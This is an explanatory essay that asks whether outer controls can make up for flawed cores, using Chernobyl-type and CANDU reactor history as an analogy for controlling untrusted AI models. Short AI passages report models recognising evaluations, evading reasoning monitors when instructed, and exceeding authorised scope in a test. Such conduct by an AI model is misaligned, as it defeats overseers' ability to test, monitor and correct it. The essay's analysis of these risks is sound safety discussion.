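# Can outer controls make up for an untrusted AI model? The record of reactors with inherent design flaws

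## Flawed reactors, untrusted models and the controls around them

Some nuclear reactors have a weakness in the core, the fuel region where the chain reaction takes place. Others have a reasonably sound core inside a building too weak to contain what a bad accident would release. Both kinds have produced electricity for decades. Engineers added controls around them (shutdown systems, stronger barriers, vents, limits on how operators may run the plant), and regulators decided whether they could accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after those measures.

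Developers of artificial intelligence face a similar decision. They cannot yet show that their most capable models will behave well everywhere, so they too put controls around them. For both technologies, the "core" is the part that produces both the benefit and the danger, which is either the reactor's fuel region or the AI model. An "outer control" is anything outside the core that limits harm. An "untrusted model" is one whose good behaviour nobody has shown well enough to rely on. How far can outer controls make up for an untrusted model?

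### Why losing water can raise the power

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it splits about 80% of the time, according to *The Fission Process and Heat Production*, a training manual of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Each split releases heat and two or three new neutrons. The power holds steady if, on average, exactly one of these neutrons splits another nucleus. Physicists call this average *k*. The power grows when *k* is above 1 and falls when it is below 1. Reactivity, defined as (*k* − 1)/*k*, measures how far the reactor is from a steady state.

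Each generation of neutrons follows the last within about a thousandth of a second, which would leave very little time to correct an excess. A reactor is manageable because a small share of the neutrons, well under 1%, appears seconds after the atom splits. While the reactivity stays below that share (written β), the chain reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so control rods, which absorb neutrons, have time to move. Above β, the power can multiply many times over in a second.

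Slow neutrons split uranium-235 more readily than fast ones, so most reactors need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. In most Western power reactors the cooling water does this job as well. If that water boils or drains away, the neutrons stay fast, more of them leak out of the core, and the chain reaction weakens before any equipment or operator has acted. (This has its own cost. In a boiling water reactor a sudden rise in pressure collapses the steam bubbles and the power jumps, so the designers have to provide for that.)

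Two other designs keep the moderator, which slows the neutrons, separate from the coolant. The Soviet RBMK, the type at Chernobyl, uses graphite blocks as its moderator. The Canadian CANDU uses heavy water, made with a heavier form of hydrogen, and keeps it apart from the channels that hold the fuel and its coolant. If either reactor loses its coolant, the moderator remains. According to the World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors*, the cooling water in an RBMK absorbs a significant number of neutrons and steam absorbs fewer, so boiling leaves more neutrons free to split uranium.

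*CANDU Void Reactivity* (Rouben, 2005) explains why a CANDU reactor gains reactivity when it loses coolant. Coolant around the fuel slows some neutrons to energies at which uranium-238, the more common form of uranium, captures them and so removes them from the chain reaction. Without coolant, more of these neutrons avoid capture and reach the moderator, and more fast neutrons split atoms on their way out of the fuel. Losing all the coolant adds about 10 to 12 thousandths to the reactivity of a core with a normal mix of fuel, and 15 to 18 thousandths with fresh fuel. Both increases exceed β, but the coolant takes time to escape, so the reactivity is not added all at once.

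The void coefficient is the change in a reactor's reactivity per unit of steam or empty space. If it is positive, a rise in power makes more steam, which raises the power further. Regulators disagree about whether a positive coefficient rules out a design. German licensing requires proof that the coefficient is always negative, according to the European Nuclear Society's *Steam bubble coefficient*. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, in *Positive Void Coefficient of Reactivity and CANDUs* (2015), calls the positive coefficient a "well-understood design characteristic" and relies on equipment to deal with it.

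### The usual order of defences

No nuclear regulator relies on a single safeguard. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), lists four physical barriers between the radioactive material and the public in a water-cooled reactor: the fuel material, the metal tube around it, the closed cooling circuit and the containment, which is normally a strong, nearly leak-tight structure.

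Other systems protect those barriers. For a core that can run away, the most urgent is fast shutdown, or scram, which stops the chain reaction by putting neutron-absorbing material into the core. In American reactors, the control rods go in within two to four seconds, according to the NRC. The core still needs cooling afterward, because the fragments of split atoms keep decaying and giving off heat, and the fuel tubes can be damaged above about 1,800 °F (980 °C).

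The advisory group sorts all these measures into five levels:

1. careful design and construction, so that little goes wrong
2. control systems that catch deviations
3. safety systems for the accidents the designers planned for
4. management of accidents worse than those
5. emergency measures outside the plant

It puts prevention first because a plant behaves less predictably the further it strays from normal operation. It also calls for the levels to be independent, because one fire or flood can disable several of them together (a common-cause failure). Managing severe accidents, the fourth level, "may not be used to excuse design deficiencies at prior levels". This rule forbids using the fourth level to justify a poor design, but it does not forbid using a fast shutdown system, at the third level, to counter a known property of the core.

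An earlier IAEA document, *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), distinguishes inherent safety from engineered safety. A design is inherently safe against a hazard when the choice of materials or concept eliminates that hazard. For example, a plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe against fire. Engineered safety makes a remaining hazard acceptable by adding equipment, which can still fail, even if rarely. The document adds that a practical power reactor apparently cannot be inherently safe in every respect, because its fuel inevitably produces radioactive fragments that give off heat. Every reactor therefore depends on outer controls to some extent, though some depend on them more than others.

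### Three kinds of defect

How much the outer controls must do depends on the reactor's flaw. In a core whose power can run away, such as that of the RBMK or the CANDU, the outer control has to be fast. The task is demanding but well defined, because engineers can calculate how quickly the reactivity rises after a pipe breaks, then build and test a shutdown system against that figure.

A reactor with a sound core but a poor enclosure needs strengthening around the core rather than in it. The usual example is the VVER-440/230, an early Soviet pressurized water reactor. *VVER-440 Model 230*, a profile by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, calls the design more forgiving than Western ones in some respects, because its six cooling loops hold a great deal of water. But its enclosure can handle the break of only one four-inch pipe, and after a larger break it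 vents to the atmosphere through nine big valves. Engineers call this weaker kind of enclosure a confinement, to distinguish it from a containment, which is built for the rupture of the largest pipe. The reactor is also sound only in a relative sense, as PNNL lists missing emergency cooling systems and a reactor vessel that grows brittle with age.

Some reactors had cores whose behaviour their operators did not understand. Britain built the two Windscale piles, air-cooled graphite reactors that made plutonium for bombs, before its engineers knew that graphite under neutron bombardment stores energy and can release it as sudden heat. They learned this from an unplanned release in 1952, according to EBSCO's *England's Windscale Reactor Releases Radiation*, and began shutting the reactors down at intervals to release the energy deliberately. In October 1957, during the eighth such release, one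 pile caught fire. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the operation was still little understood at the time, and the pile clearly had too few instruments for it. The operators' written guidance was a memo of fewer than a hundred words. The official inquiry blamed the fire on a second heating that they had applied too soon and too fast.

That procedure was an outer control, and it had worked tolerably well several times. Its weakness was that the people who wrote it only partly understood what they were controlling.

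Better instruments do not always solve this problem. In 1989 and 1990, the power of Phénix, a French fast-neutron reactor, dropped very suddenly four times. *New investigations of the Phenix negative reactivity events* (2012) reports that a large research programme in the 1990s failed to explain the drops well, and proposes a new scenario after further tests. Simulations showed that fuel assemblies moving outward could produce such a signal. A drop in power is harmless in itself, but if outward movement lowers the power of such a core, inward movement should raise it. An operator who cannot explain the drops therefore has little basis for ruling out a rise.

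### Why a model may be untrusted

AI models belong mostly with Windscale and Phénix. Developers make a language model in two stages, a process that *From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) describes critically. In pre-training, a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of writing. Most of the model's abilities come from this stage. In post-training, developers reward the behaviour they want and discourage the rest. Both stages shape what the model does, but neither produces a readable statement of its aims. Developers have to infer those aims from its behaviour, and can infer them wrongly. Aydin and colleagues point out that even well-meant further training can undo a model's good conduct. The worry that a model will pursue aims, or use means, that its developers did not intend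 is generally called misalignment.

AI developers do not claim to understand their systems fully. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, says it "is often difficult to predict, even for developers" why models acquire new capabilities and behave as they do.

More testing is a limited remedy because the strongest models can often recognise a test. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the newsletter Transformer reported that the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated much more often than its predecessor's had. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with early access, concluded that this made its own tests "somewhat useless", in Transformer's paraphrase. Good results on such tests may reflect good aims or only good behaviour during the test. Reactor engineers have not had to deal with this problem, because fuel does not behave better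 during an inspection.

### The controls around a model

A language model by itself only produces text. It acts on the world when other software carries out the actions specified in the text, such as running a program, sending a message or opening a file. Each outer control operates somewhere along the path from text to action.

| Control | How it works | Nearest reactor counterpart |
|---|---|---|
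| Sandbox | An isolated computer environment runs the model's actions and gives them no route out except those the developer opens | Containment |
| Monitoring | People or a second program read the model's actions, and its written reasoning where there is any, and raise an alarm | Instruments and protection system |
| Filters on input and output | Software blocks dangerous requests on the way in and dangerous answers on the way out | Filters on a vent or chimney |
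| Limits on access | The developer restricts who may use the model and which tools, accounts and data it can reach | Operating limits |
| Human approval | A person confirms certain actions before the software carries them out | Operator sign-off |
| Shutdown | The developer stops the model and withdraws its permissions | Fast shutdown |

Training a model to refuse harmful requests is often listed with these controls, for instance in Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. But it changes the model itself, so counting it as an outer layer makes the layers look more independent than they are. Monitoring a model's written reasoning is only partly an outer control, because the monitor sits outside the model but works only if the model writes down what matters. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitors when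 testers instructed them to. It also found Astra less likely overall than its predecessor to violate security and safety restrictions.

AI developers have borrowed both the idea of defence in depth and the term from nuclear safety. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind appeals to it against misuse and that OpenAI lists it as a core principle. The paper argues that no single technique guarantees enough safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) agrees that layers help, including controls outside the model, but doubts that they will be enough on their own. An update to that report, summarised in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, found that 12 companies had published safety frameworks in 2025, that outsiders could hardly verify them, and that safeguards against misuse were still vulnerable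 to sophisticated attackers.

AI governance researchers often compare AI to nuclear reactors. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews that work and finds the research on domestic safety regulation fairly optimistic about adapting proven frameworks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel among the industries it examines, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophe are less clear for AI. The better reason for the comparison is that reactors provide decades of evidence on which remedies worked for a technology with known flaws in the core and owners with strong reasons to keep running it. The main difference is that a capable model may look for gaps in the controls around it, unlike a reactor core. This could undermine much of the analogy, and is examined separately after the reactor evidence.

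### Three candidate answers

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission holds that outer controls can be enough for Canada's reactors. These reactors still have a positive void coefficient, but two independent fast shutdown systems deal with it, and the Commission points to more than 35 years of safe operation. If the Commission is right, a flaw in the core does not by itself rule out safe operation, at least where engineers can measure the flaw.

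Outer controls can be enough for a limited time and a limited use. Lithuania kept running two RBMK reactors after the post-Chernobyl modifications, then closed them early, in 2004 and 2009, as a condition of joining the European Union, according to the World Nuclear Association. For AI, the limit may come from models becoming more capable. According to the 2026 safety report quoted by Computer Weekly, it is unclear whether current safeguards will work well enough on more capable systems. If a sandbox contains one model on one kind of task, that may be little evidence that it will contain the model's successor.

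The third answer is that only changing the core will work. Aydin and colleagues argue that engineers learned from Chernobyl that adding an external safety device to an unsafe design is not enough, and that developers should therefore build values into a model from the start of training. There is some evidence that developers can change the core. Drawing on a July 2026 incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model will exceed its authorised scope when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The difference is large, although Astra's ability to recognise tests makes its result harder to interpret.

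The historical half of the argument is weaker. Aydin and colleagues concede that early training in values might be one more layer rather than a complete solution. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission notes that the Chernobyl reactor had a single shutdown system and only partial containment. Because its outer controls were bad as well as its core, the accident alone is a poor guide to whether good controls would have been enough.

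## Chernobyl-type reactors: the main repairs were made to the core

The repairs made after Chernobyl are a better guide to whether outer controls can make up for a design flaw than the accident itself. Between 1987 and 1991, Soviet engineers altered both the core and the shutdown system of every Chernobyl-type (RBMK) reactor still in service, and they published figures for most of the changes. Those figures help identify which repairs the reactors needed most.

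### The core and its rods before 1986

Much of the evidence comes from the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the advisory group that wrote it. Its annexes include two Soviet investigations, one by a commission that N. A. Shteynberg chaired for the nuclear regulator and one by a working group of experts under A. A. Abagyan.

An RBMK-1000 core is a stack of graphite 7 metres high and almost 12 metres across. The fuel sits in vertical tubes, and water boils as it rises past the fuel. The core is so big that the chain reaction in one region has little effect on distant regions, and operators have to balance the power almost as if they were running several reactors at once.

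The void coefficient rose as the fuel aged. A new core held around 200 fixed absorbers to soak up the surplus neutrons from fresh fuel, and its void coefficient was slightly negative. As the fuel burned, operators removed absorbers to get more energy from the uranium. At Leningrad 1, the first reactor of the series, the measured coefficient rose from −0.2β with 211 absorbers to +5.1β with 32, where β is the share of neutrons that appear late. Chernobyl 4 had one fixed absorber left in April 1986.

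The designers had calculated that losing the water would first add about 2β of reactivity and then stop the chain reaction, so they did not study how to shut the reactor down after a coolant leak. Calculations from 1980 onward put the increase at about 5β, with nothing to bring it back down.

The control rods were also flawed. Below each rod's absorbing section hung a length of graphite, the displacer, which kept water out of the channel when an operator raised the absorber. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so the displacer made reactivity change more when a rod moved. But it was shorter than the core. When the rod was fully raised, the displacer hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed this water out, and reactivity at the bottom of the core rose before the absorber reached it. Engineers call this the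 positive scram effect. The rods also took 18 seconds to travel the full distance, because the water in their narrow channels slowed them.

The only safeguard against both faults was a rule that the operating reactivity margin must be at least 15. This margin is the number of control rods' worth of absorption in the core, with a partly inserted rod counting as a fraction. Operators believed they needed the margin to keep the power even across the core. They did not know that a low margin also made the void coefficient worse, or see the need to keep some rods partly inserted, where they could act at once. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure.

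### The night of 25–26 April 1986

The crew of Unit 4 was preparing to test whether a turbine coasting to a stop after a power failure could briefly keep driving the cooling pumps. They began lowering the power early on 25 April. In the afternoon the Kiev grid controller asked them to wait, and they held the reactor at half power, about 1,600 megawatts of heat, until 23:10. At 00:28 the next day, while they were switching between control systems, the power fell to about 30 megawatts.

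After such a drop in power, xenon-135, a fission by-product that strongly absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel. The operators withdrew more rods to overcome it and steadied the reactor at 200 megawatts, well below the 700 in the test plan. A calculation after the accident put the margin at 8 rods. With eight pumps running and little heat to remove, the water entered the core only about 3 °C below boiling, so a small rise in power could produce a lot of steam near the bottom.

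The test began at 01:23:04. Four pumps slowed with the turbine, and over the next 35 seconds the flow of water fell by 10 to 15%. According to Shteynberg's commission, the power did not rise during this time and nothing required the crew to intervene. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons the commission could not establish.

The rods started down together, nearly all from the top. They moved at roughly 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite needed about three seconds to push out the water below it. The chain reaction weakened in the upper core and strengthened in the lower core. Three seconds after the operator pressed the button, alarms showed the power above 530 megawatts and climbing too fast. The heat boiled more water near the bottom, and because of the positive void coefficient, the steam raised the power further. Fuel broke up and burst its tubes.

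The space around the core could vent the steam from at most two burst tubes at once, but more than two burst. The pressure lifted the heavy cover plate, which tore the remaining tubes and jammed the control rods about halfway down. Steam then formed throughout the core, adding the full reactivity that came from losing the water.

Part of this account is a reconstruction. Abagyan's group simulated the first seconds with three models, whose estimates of the surge ranged from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting power. None of them reproduced the alarms at three seconds. The IAEA group thought that steam formed as the water flow fell had probably also added some reactivity, and it called the insertion of the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor". It also listed other events, such as a pump failure or a burst fuel tube near the bottom of the core, that could have started nearly the same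 accident without a shutdown command. New rods alone would not have protected the reactor from those events.

### A fault the designers knew about

The IAEA's advisory group had published its first report in September 1986, soon after a meeting in Vienna at which Soviet scientists blamed the operators almost entirely. By 1992 several of the operators' supposed violations had turned out to be allowed. No rule had forbidden running below 700 megawatts. The chief engineer had authorised the crew to disconnect the emergency core cooling. Normal procedure at low power required them to block one automatic shutdown signal. The first report had said this signal would have saved the reactor, but the group withdrew that statement. The signal would have sent down the same rods, and might only have destroyed the reactor a little sooner.

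The group shifted the emphasis to the reactor's design and to the organisations that had approved it. It still faulted the operators, who had let the margin fall below its limit and had changed the test on the spot when the reactor did not reach the planned power.

Those organisations had years of warning. In November 1975 an accident at Leningrad 1 released radioactivity, and the official explanation was a badly made fuel tube. In Shteynberg's reading, the ministry commission that followed understood that the reactor's own characteristics were the cause. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, responsible for the reactor's science, called for an additional, faster shutdown system. In 1977 the chief design engineer proposed driving short rods up from below on a shutdown signal, but most units, including Chernobyl 4, did not get this change. In late 1983 engineers measured the positive scram effect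 while starting up Ignalina 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl 4. The chief design engineer informed the other plants and announced limits on withdrawing rods completely, but nobody imposed them. Apparently most of those involved thought the dangerous conditions would never arise.

The shutdown system was weak partly because of the electricity grid. RBMKs supplied a large share of the power on their networks, and the design documents allowed a rapid drop of all the rods only when the plant lost its own power supply. Shteynberg's commission concluded that the designers had judged the emergency system by its effect on electricity supply rather than by its proper function, nuclear safety. The commission also found that the plant's safety report listed no departures from Soviet safety rules, although there were many. Because the flaw was not officially acknowledged, nobody developed measures to compensate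 for it.

### The repairs, one at a time

Soviet authorities announced the main measures within about six weeks of the accident, which is further evidence that the engineers already knew what was wrong.

Engineers put fixed absorbers back into the core, 30 at first and eventually 80 to 90 in each reactor. With more absorbers present, the water accounts for a smaller share of the neutrons absorbed, so losing the water frees fewer neutrons. But the absorbers also capture neutrons that could have split uranium, and they take up channels that could have held fuel.

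Operators also had to keep more control rods in the core. The normal margin rose from 26–30 rods to 43–48, or to 43–45 according to Lederman, in *Nuclear Safety Aspects*, a summary of an international expert forum held in 1996. The lowest permitted margin rose from 15 to 30. Inserted rods lower the void coefficient much as fixed absorbers do. They are also already in a position to act when a shutdown begins. Calculations cited by Shteynberg's commission show how much this matters:

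- with a margin of about 30, the old rods had a strong braking effect
- with 15, they removed less than β in the first six seconds
- with 7, they added reactivity for the first eight seconds

The larger margin wastes more neutrons and gives operators less flexibility. If reactor power drops, as it did at Unit 4, they can no longer pull out nearly all the rods to overcome the xenon. They have to shut the reactor down and wait for the xenon to decay.

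These absorbers would have left too few neutrons to sustain the chain reaction, so the engineers raised the share of uranium-235 in the fuel from 2% to 2.4%. Richer fuel costs more, and the plants could not recover the expense by leaving it in the reactor longer. Fuel that has burned longer contains less uranium-235 and more plutonium, which makes the void coefficient more positive again, so the IAEA group warned that the benefit would last only if operators kept to the old fuel life.

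Together, these three changes cut the reactivity gained from losing the water from about 5β to about 1β. Shutdown rods have time to work if the gain is below 1β, and the Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) put it below that level in *Nuclear safety in EU candidate countries* (2000).

The control rods needed replacing. The new rods have longer absorbing sections and leave no column of water at the bottom of the channel when raised. As an interim measure, plants reset the upper stops so that the old rods always stayed 1.2 metres inside the core. Engineers also modified the drives, which cut full insertion time from 18 seconds to 12. Abagyan's group estimated that the new rods and drives made the shutdown several times more effective in its first few seconds. Most of the cost was for equipment, since a reactor like Chernobyl 4 had 211 rods.

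The last major repair was a new fast shutdown system with 24 rods of its own. A thin film of water cools the walls of its channels and the rods move through gas, so they meet far less resistance. The engineers specified that the system should remove more than 2β in under 2.5 seconds. According to the World Nuclear Association, tests in 1987 and 1988 at Ignalina and Leningrad, the first plants to have the system, confirmed those figures. The rods stay out of the core until they are needed, so they use up no fuel in normal running.

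New rules also bar operators from running an RBMK steadily below 700 megawatts, and bypassing the emergency protection now takes two keys. The control room now displays the reactivity margin, which a computer recalculates every five minutes.

| Repair | What it changed | Before | After | Cost to operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed absorbers | Core | 1 left at Chernobyl 4 | 80–90 | Lost neutrons and fuel channels |
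| Normal rod margin | Core, maintained by an operating rule | 26–30 rods | 43–48 rods | Lost neutrons, less room to manoeuvre |
| Uranium-235 in the fuel | Core | 2% | 2.4% | Dearer fuel with no longer life |
| Control rods and drives | Outer control | Could add reactivity at first; 18 s to insert | No water column below; 12 s to insert | New rods and drives |
| Fast shutdown system | Outer control | None | More than 2β removed in under 2.5 s | One more system to maintain |

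### Which repairs dealt with the Chernobyl sequence

A control rod works inside the core, but it counts as an outer control because it is there to limit the chain reaction. The rods used in 1986 became dangerous in conditions where nobody had tested them. Replacing them removed the most likely trigger of the accident, because a shutdown command no longer pushes water out of the bottom of the core.

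The positive void coefficient then turned a local surge into the destruction of the reactor, and new rods do not change that coefficient. A fast shutdown system can counter it only up to a point. The designers sized theirs to offset a complete loss of coolant, which adds about β in the repaired core but added about 5β in the old one. If the new system had removed 2β in the old core, about 3β would have remained while the ordinary rods were still on their way down, far more than enough for the power to run away. The new outer control was adequate because the engineers had also changed the core.

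This gives some support to the lesson Aydin and colleagues drew from Chernobyl, that an external device cannot make an unsafe design safe. But the evidence covers only this reactor and this device. Soviet engineers might have built a larger shutdown system, and Canada relies on fast shutdown for its CANDU reactors.

Measurements, simulations and a full-scale test all suggest that the repairs worked. Afanasieva, Burlakov and colleagues (1993) reported measurements from the modified reactors and concluded that the changes preclude another accident of the Chernobyl type. Abagyan's group ran its three models again with the new values and found that the reactor shut down quickly enough. But these models had failed to reproduce the alarms of 1986, and WENRA later noted that programs for simulating RBMK cores had been checked less than those for ordinary water-cooled reactors. Engineers had also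 tested the fast shutdown system itself at full scale. Lederman's forum, which included critics of the reactor, had "no doubt" that the faults behind Chernobyl were much reduced.

WENRA's reservations about the shutdown function concerned other accidents. The ordinary rods and the fast system are not fully independent or different enough in design, so a common-cause failure could affect both. The fast system also cannot keep the reactor shut down if the control rods' channels lose their cooling water, because that loss also adds reactivity. The designers had considered such an accident too improbable to plan for. Reviewers in an IAEA programme agreed that every RBMK needed another shutdown system, completely independent of the existing ones and different in design.

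### No full containment

None of these programmes gave an RBMK a full containment, perhaps because of the reactor's layout. A single leak-tight building would have to enclose the whole cooling circuit, which runs through 1,661 fuel channels and on to pumps, distribution pipes and large steam drums. It would also have to accommodate fuel changes while the reactor is running.

The later units have a partial confinement called the accident localisation system. Leak-tight rooms surround the parts of the circuit that the designers considered most important, and steam from a broken pipe passes into pools of water and condenses. The upper ends of the fuel channels, the pipes that carry steam from them, the steam drums and the upper part of the return pipes lie outside these rooms. WENRA warned that operators could not isolate a break there, and that the rooms normally leak much more than they were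 designed to, even where they meet national limits. The six first-generation units that were in service or awaiting repair around 1990 had no such system.

At Smolensk 3, the newest RBMK, engineers enlarged the vents around the core to handle steam from nine or ten burst tubes instead of two, still a tiny fraction of the 1,661 in the reactor. Abagyan's group pointed to two earlier incidents in which a fuel channel was almost totally destroyed and its neighbours survived. Those incidents give some reassurance about a single failure, but a power surge like that of 1986 damages many channels at once.

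Lederman wrote that the upgrade programmes often relied on "compensating solutions" where the standard remedy was hard to fit. For example, because the first-generation units had no leak-tight rooms to catch the steam, Soviet engineers tried to make a break in a large pipe so unlikely that they could treat it as hypothetical. They studied how cracks grow, worked out which sizes were critical, and between 1986 and 1990 inspected the welds of the biggest pipes with ultrasound. Full inspections were to follow every four years.

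This approach relies on better prevention instead of a barrier, so if an inspector misses a crack, there is no enclosure to limit the consequences. WENRA reported that inspectors had found a large number of defects in RBMK pipework, many of them the kind that corrosion causes. It judged that even Ignalina's programme to rule out pipe breaks could not provide as much safety as the equivalent Western method.

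It is less clear that a containment would have made much difference in 1986. Shteynberg's commission thought nobody had done enough research to say it would have, but it criticised the designers for ignoring a barrier that other countries had adopted in the 1960s and 1970s.

### Two verdicts, and the reactors still running

Experts were fairly optimistic in 1996. According to Lederman's summary, the known deficiencies of the second- and third-generation units could be overcome in a way broadly consistent with defence in depth, and the parties had already agreed on many of the steps. Western countries seriously doubted that upgrading the first-generation units was feasible or worth the money. The forum replied that existing programmes addressed most of the safety concerns, even if they did not always copy the newer units. It saw finance as perhaps the main remaining problem.

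Four years later, WENRA applied a stricter test, asking whether the plants could match Western European reactors of the same age. It concluded that the RBMK's last barrier was not comparable to theirs and that the two Lithuanian units could not realistically reach that level. Both groups accepted that the engineers had greatly reduced the danger of another runaway, but they disagreed mainly about how much weight to give everything else, above all the missing containment.

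Only Russia still operates RBMKs. Kursk 3 and 4 were both running in October 2026, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *На Курской АЭС впервые загрузили усовершенствованное ядерное топливо* (2026). The World Nuclear Association lists planned closing dates of 2029 and 2031 for these two units; 2028, 2030 and 2050 for the three at Smolensk; and 2025 and 2026 for Leningrad 3 and 4. The Leningrad units would need licence extensions to run beyond 2026.

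The owner of Kursk 4 wants to run the unit for five more years. The plant's director, Aleksandr Uvakin, told Теляшев (2026), in *Директор Курской АЭС назвал срок продления работы 4-го энергоблока*, that five years made the most sense economically and for safety. The unit could become the longest-running RBMK-1000. If the five years start in 2031, it would run for about 50 years, longer than the 45 that the World Nuclear Association describes as realistic. Uvakin also told Кашеварова (2026), in *Директор Курской АЭС рассказал о требованиях к продлению срока службы 4-го блока*, that the unit must meet every safety criterion and that the regulator, Rostekhnadzor, always attaches operating conditions to an extended licence.

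The core repair is still changing. By 2000 most RBMKs had begun to use fuel mixed with erbium, a neutron absorber, which made the core more stable and the separate fixed absorbers unnecessary. In October 2026 Kursk 3 and 4 received the first fuel with less erbium. The operating company, Rosenergoatom, told ПРАЙМ that the change would improve fuel use by about 5% and that, by its calculations, the reactors would remain as controllable and self-protecting as before. The regulator, Rostekhnadzor, permitted the change. Nothing in the announcement suggests that the new fuel is unsafe, but the original RBMK's large void coefficient also came from the wish to get more energy from the uranium. The regulator therefore has to check the core again each time the fuel changes.

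## Fast shutdown around a core that can run away: the Canadian reactors

Canadian engineers kept a core with a positive void coefficient and built shutdown systems strong enough to deal with it. CANDU reactors have run with this design for decades in Canada, Argentina, South Korea and elsewhere. Their record is the best evidence that outer controls can make up for a dangerous core.

Much of the difference from Chernobyl is in how much reactivity the core can gain. Luxat (2007), in *Reactivity Initiated Accidents and Loss of Shutdown*, puts the gain when a CANDU loses all its coolant at about 2.5β, half the figure for an unrepaired RBMK. The shutdown rods of the CANDU 3, a small model designed around 1990, could remove about 16β, roughly six times as much, but that helps only if they enter the core in time.

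### The first two seconds after a pipe breaks

The most demanding accident is a complete break of an inlet header, one of the large pipes that distribute cooling water to the fuel channels. The water is hot and under high pressure, so it turns to steam as it escapes. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), the state-owned company that designed the CANDU, described the timing in slides attached to the NRC's *Summary of Meeting Held with AECLT* (1994). Water can leave the channels only at a limited rate, so even the worst break adds less than 0.6β of reactivity in the first 0.3 seconds.

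The neutrons also multiply slowly enough to leave some time for shutdown. In heavy water they travel a long way before splitting another nucleus, so each generation takes about 0.9 milliseconds, at least 20 times as long as in an ordinary water-cooled reactor. Luxat considers a break that empties half the core of coolant and adds 1.5β of reactivity over about 2.5 seconds. The power then takes about 1.8 seconds to rise fivefold.

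The instruments detect the break mainly through this rise in power. Ion chambers beside the core detect neutrons, and electronics calculate how fast their number is growing. *Special Safety Systems*, a CANDU course text by Bereznai, lists this rate as the main signal for a large break, with high power and rising pressure in the reactor building as alternatives. In the CANDU 3 design, the rods drop when the power is growing faster than 10% per second.

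Three separate channels of instruments take each measurement, and any two of them can trigger a shutdown, so a single broken instrument can neither prevent a shutdown nor cause a needless one. Once two channels trigger a shutdown, relays cut the current to the electromagnetic clutches that hold the rods above the core, and springs and gravity drive the rods down. A power failure also releases the clutches, so the rods need no electricity to fall.

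Bereznai says the rods must work within two seconds. In 2009 Greg Rzentkowski, a senior official at the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, gave a shorter time of 1.2 to 1.5 seconds for shutting down the reactor, according to Electricity Forum's *Reactor design puts safety into question*. If the rods fail to stop the rise, a second system acts at a higher setting, 15% per second in the CANDU 3. Fast valves open, and compressed helium forces a neutron-absorbing liquid into the moderator.

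If both systems failed, the fuel would soon start to melt. A 1987 calculation for Pickering A, an older plant near Toronto, found that molten fuel would start to move after 3.3 seconds and the first fuel channel would burst after 3.7. This suggests a margin of a second or two, but the designers must do more than prevent a meltdown. Each system, acting alone, must shut the reactor down and keep the rest of the cooling circuit intact.

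### Falling rods and injected liquid

AECL's slides and *CANDU Reactors, Their Regulation in Canada*, a study by Charak and Kier for the NRC, describe the two shutdown systems in the CANDU 3. In this reactor, one β is a reactivity of about 0.006.

| | Shutdown rods | Liquid injection |
|---|---|---|
| Absorber | Cadmium, in 24 rods | Gadolinium nitrate dissolved in heavy water |
| Driving force | Gravity and springs | Compressed helium |
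| Way into the core | From above | Six horizontal nozzles |
| Rate of power rise that triggers it | 10% per second | 15% per second |
| Reactivity it can remove | 94 thousandths | 200 thousandths |
| Failure assumed in safety calculations | Two rods stuck | One nozzle out of action |

A second set of rods would have been simpler, but whatever jammed one set might have jammed the other. With rods and a liquid, a bent guide tube can stop only a rod, and a stuck valve only the liquid. American rules require less variety. Charak and Kier explain that the NRC requires certain plants to have a second, different way of triggering a shutdown, but both triggers may release the same rods.

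Both Canadian systems work in the moderator, which in a CANDU is cool and close to atmospheric pressure. A burst cooling pipe therefore does not push against the rods as they fall, and high-pressure coolant cannot shoot a rod out of the core.

The rods probably go first because they are easier to undo. Operators can withdraw them after dealing with the cause of the shutdown and resetting the system. The liquid has to be removed from the moderator, and removing the full 200 thousandths would take more than two days at the fastest rate in AECL's slides.

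### Why shutdown is separate from normal control

Canada learned to keep shutdown separate from control after a 1952 accident at the NRX research reactor. Engineers had converted seven of the twelve shutdown rods to help regulate the power. During a low-power experiment, mistakes with the rods' air supply sent some of them out of the core. An operator closed the valves responsible, but the rods did not go all the way back in. Another mistake then drove out another group of rods. Fuel melted in 22 places. The reaction ended after a few fuel channels burst and the heavy water drained out.

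AECL drew three lessons from NRX:

- Shutdown must not depend on the equipment that controls the power.
- It must be simple enough to be reliable, but not so sensitive that it frustrates the operators.
- Some absorbers must always be out of the core, ready to go in.

The last of these contradicted the prevailing view that a reactor was safest with every absorber inserted. W. B. Lewis pointed out in 1953 that a reactor in that state has no absorbers left to insert if its reactivity rises unexpectedly.

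In later CANDUs, each of the two shutdown systems has its own detectors, cables and power supplies, where possible from different suppliers and in different parts of the plant. If an earthquake disables the main control room, operators can use a second one in another building. The normal control system's only link to the rods is that it winds them back up after a shutdown, and the circuits for its motors are separate from those for the clutches. Data can pass from a shutdown computer to a screen, but a faulty screen cannot send anything back.

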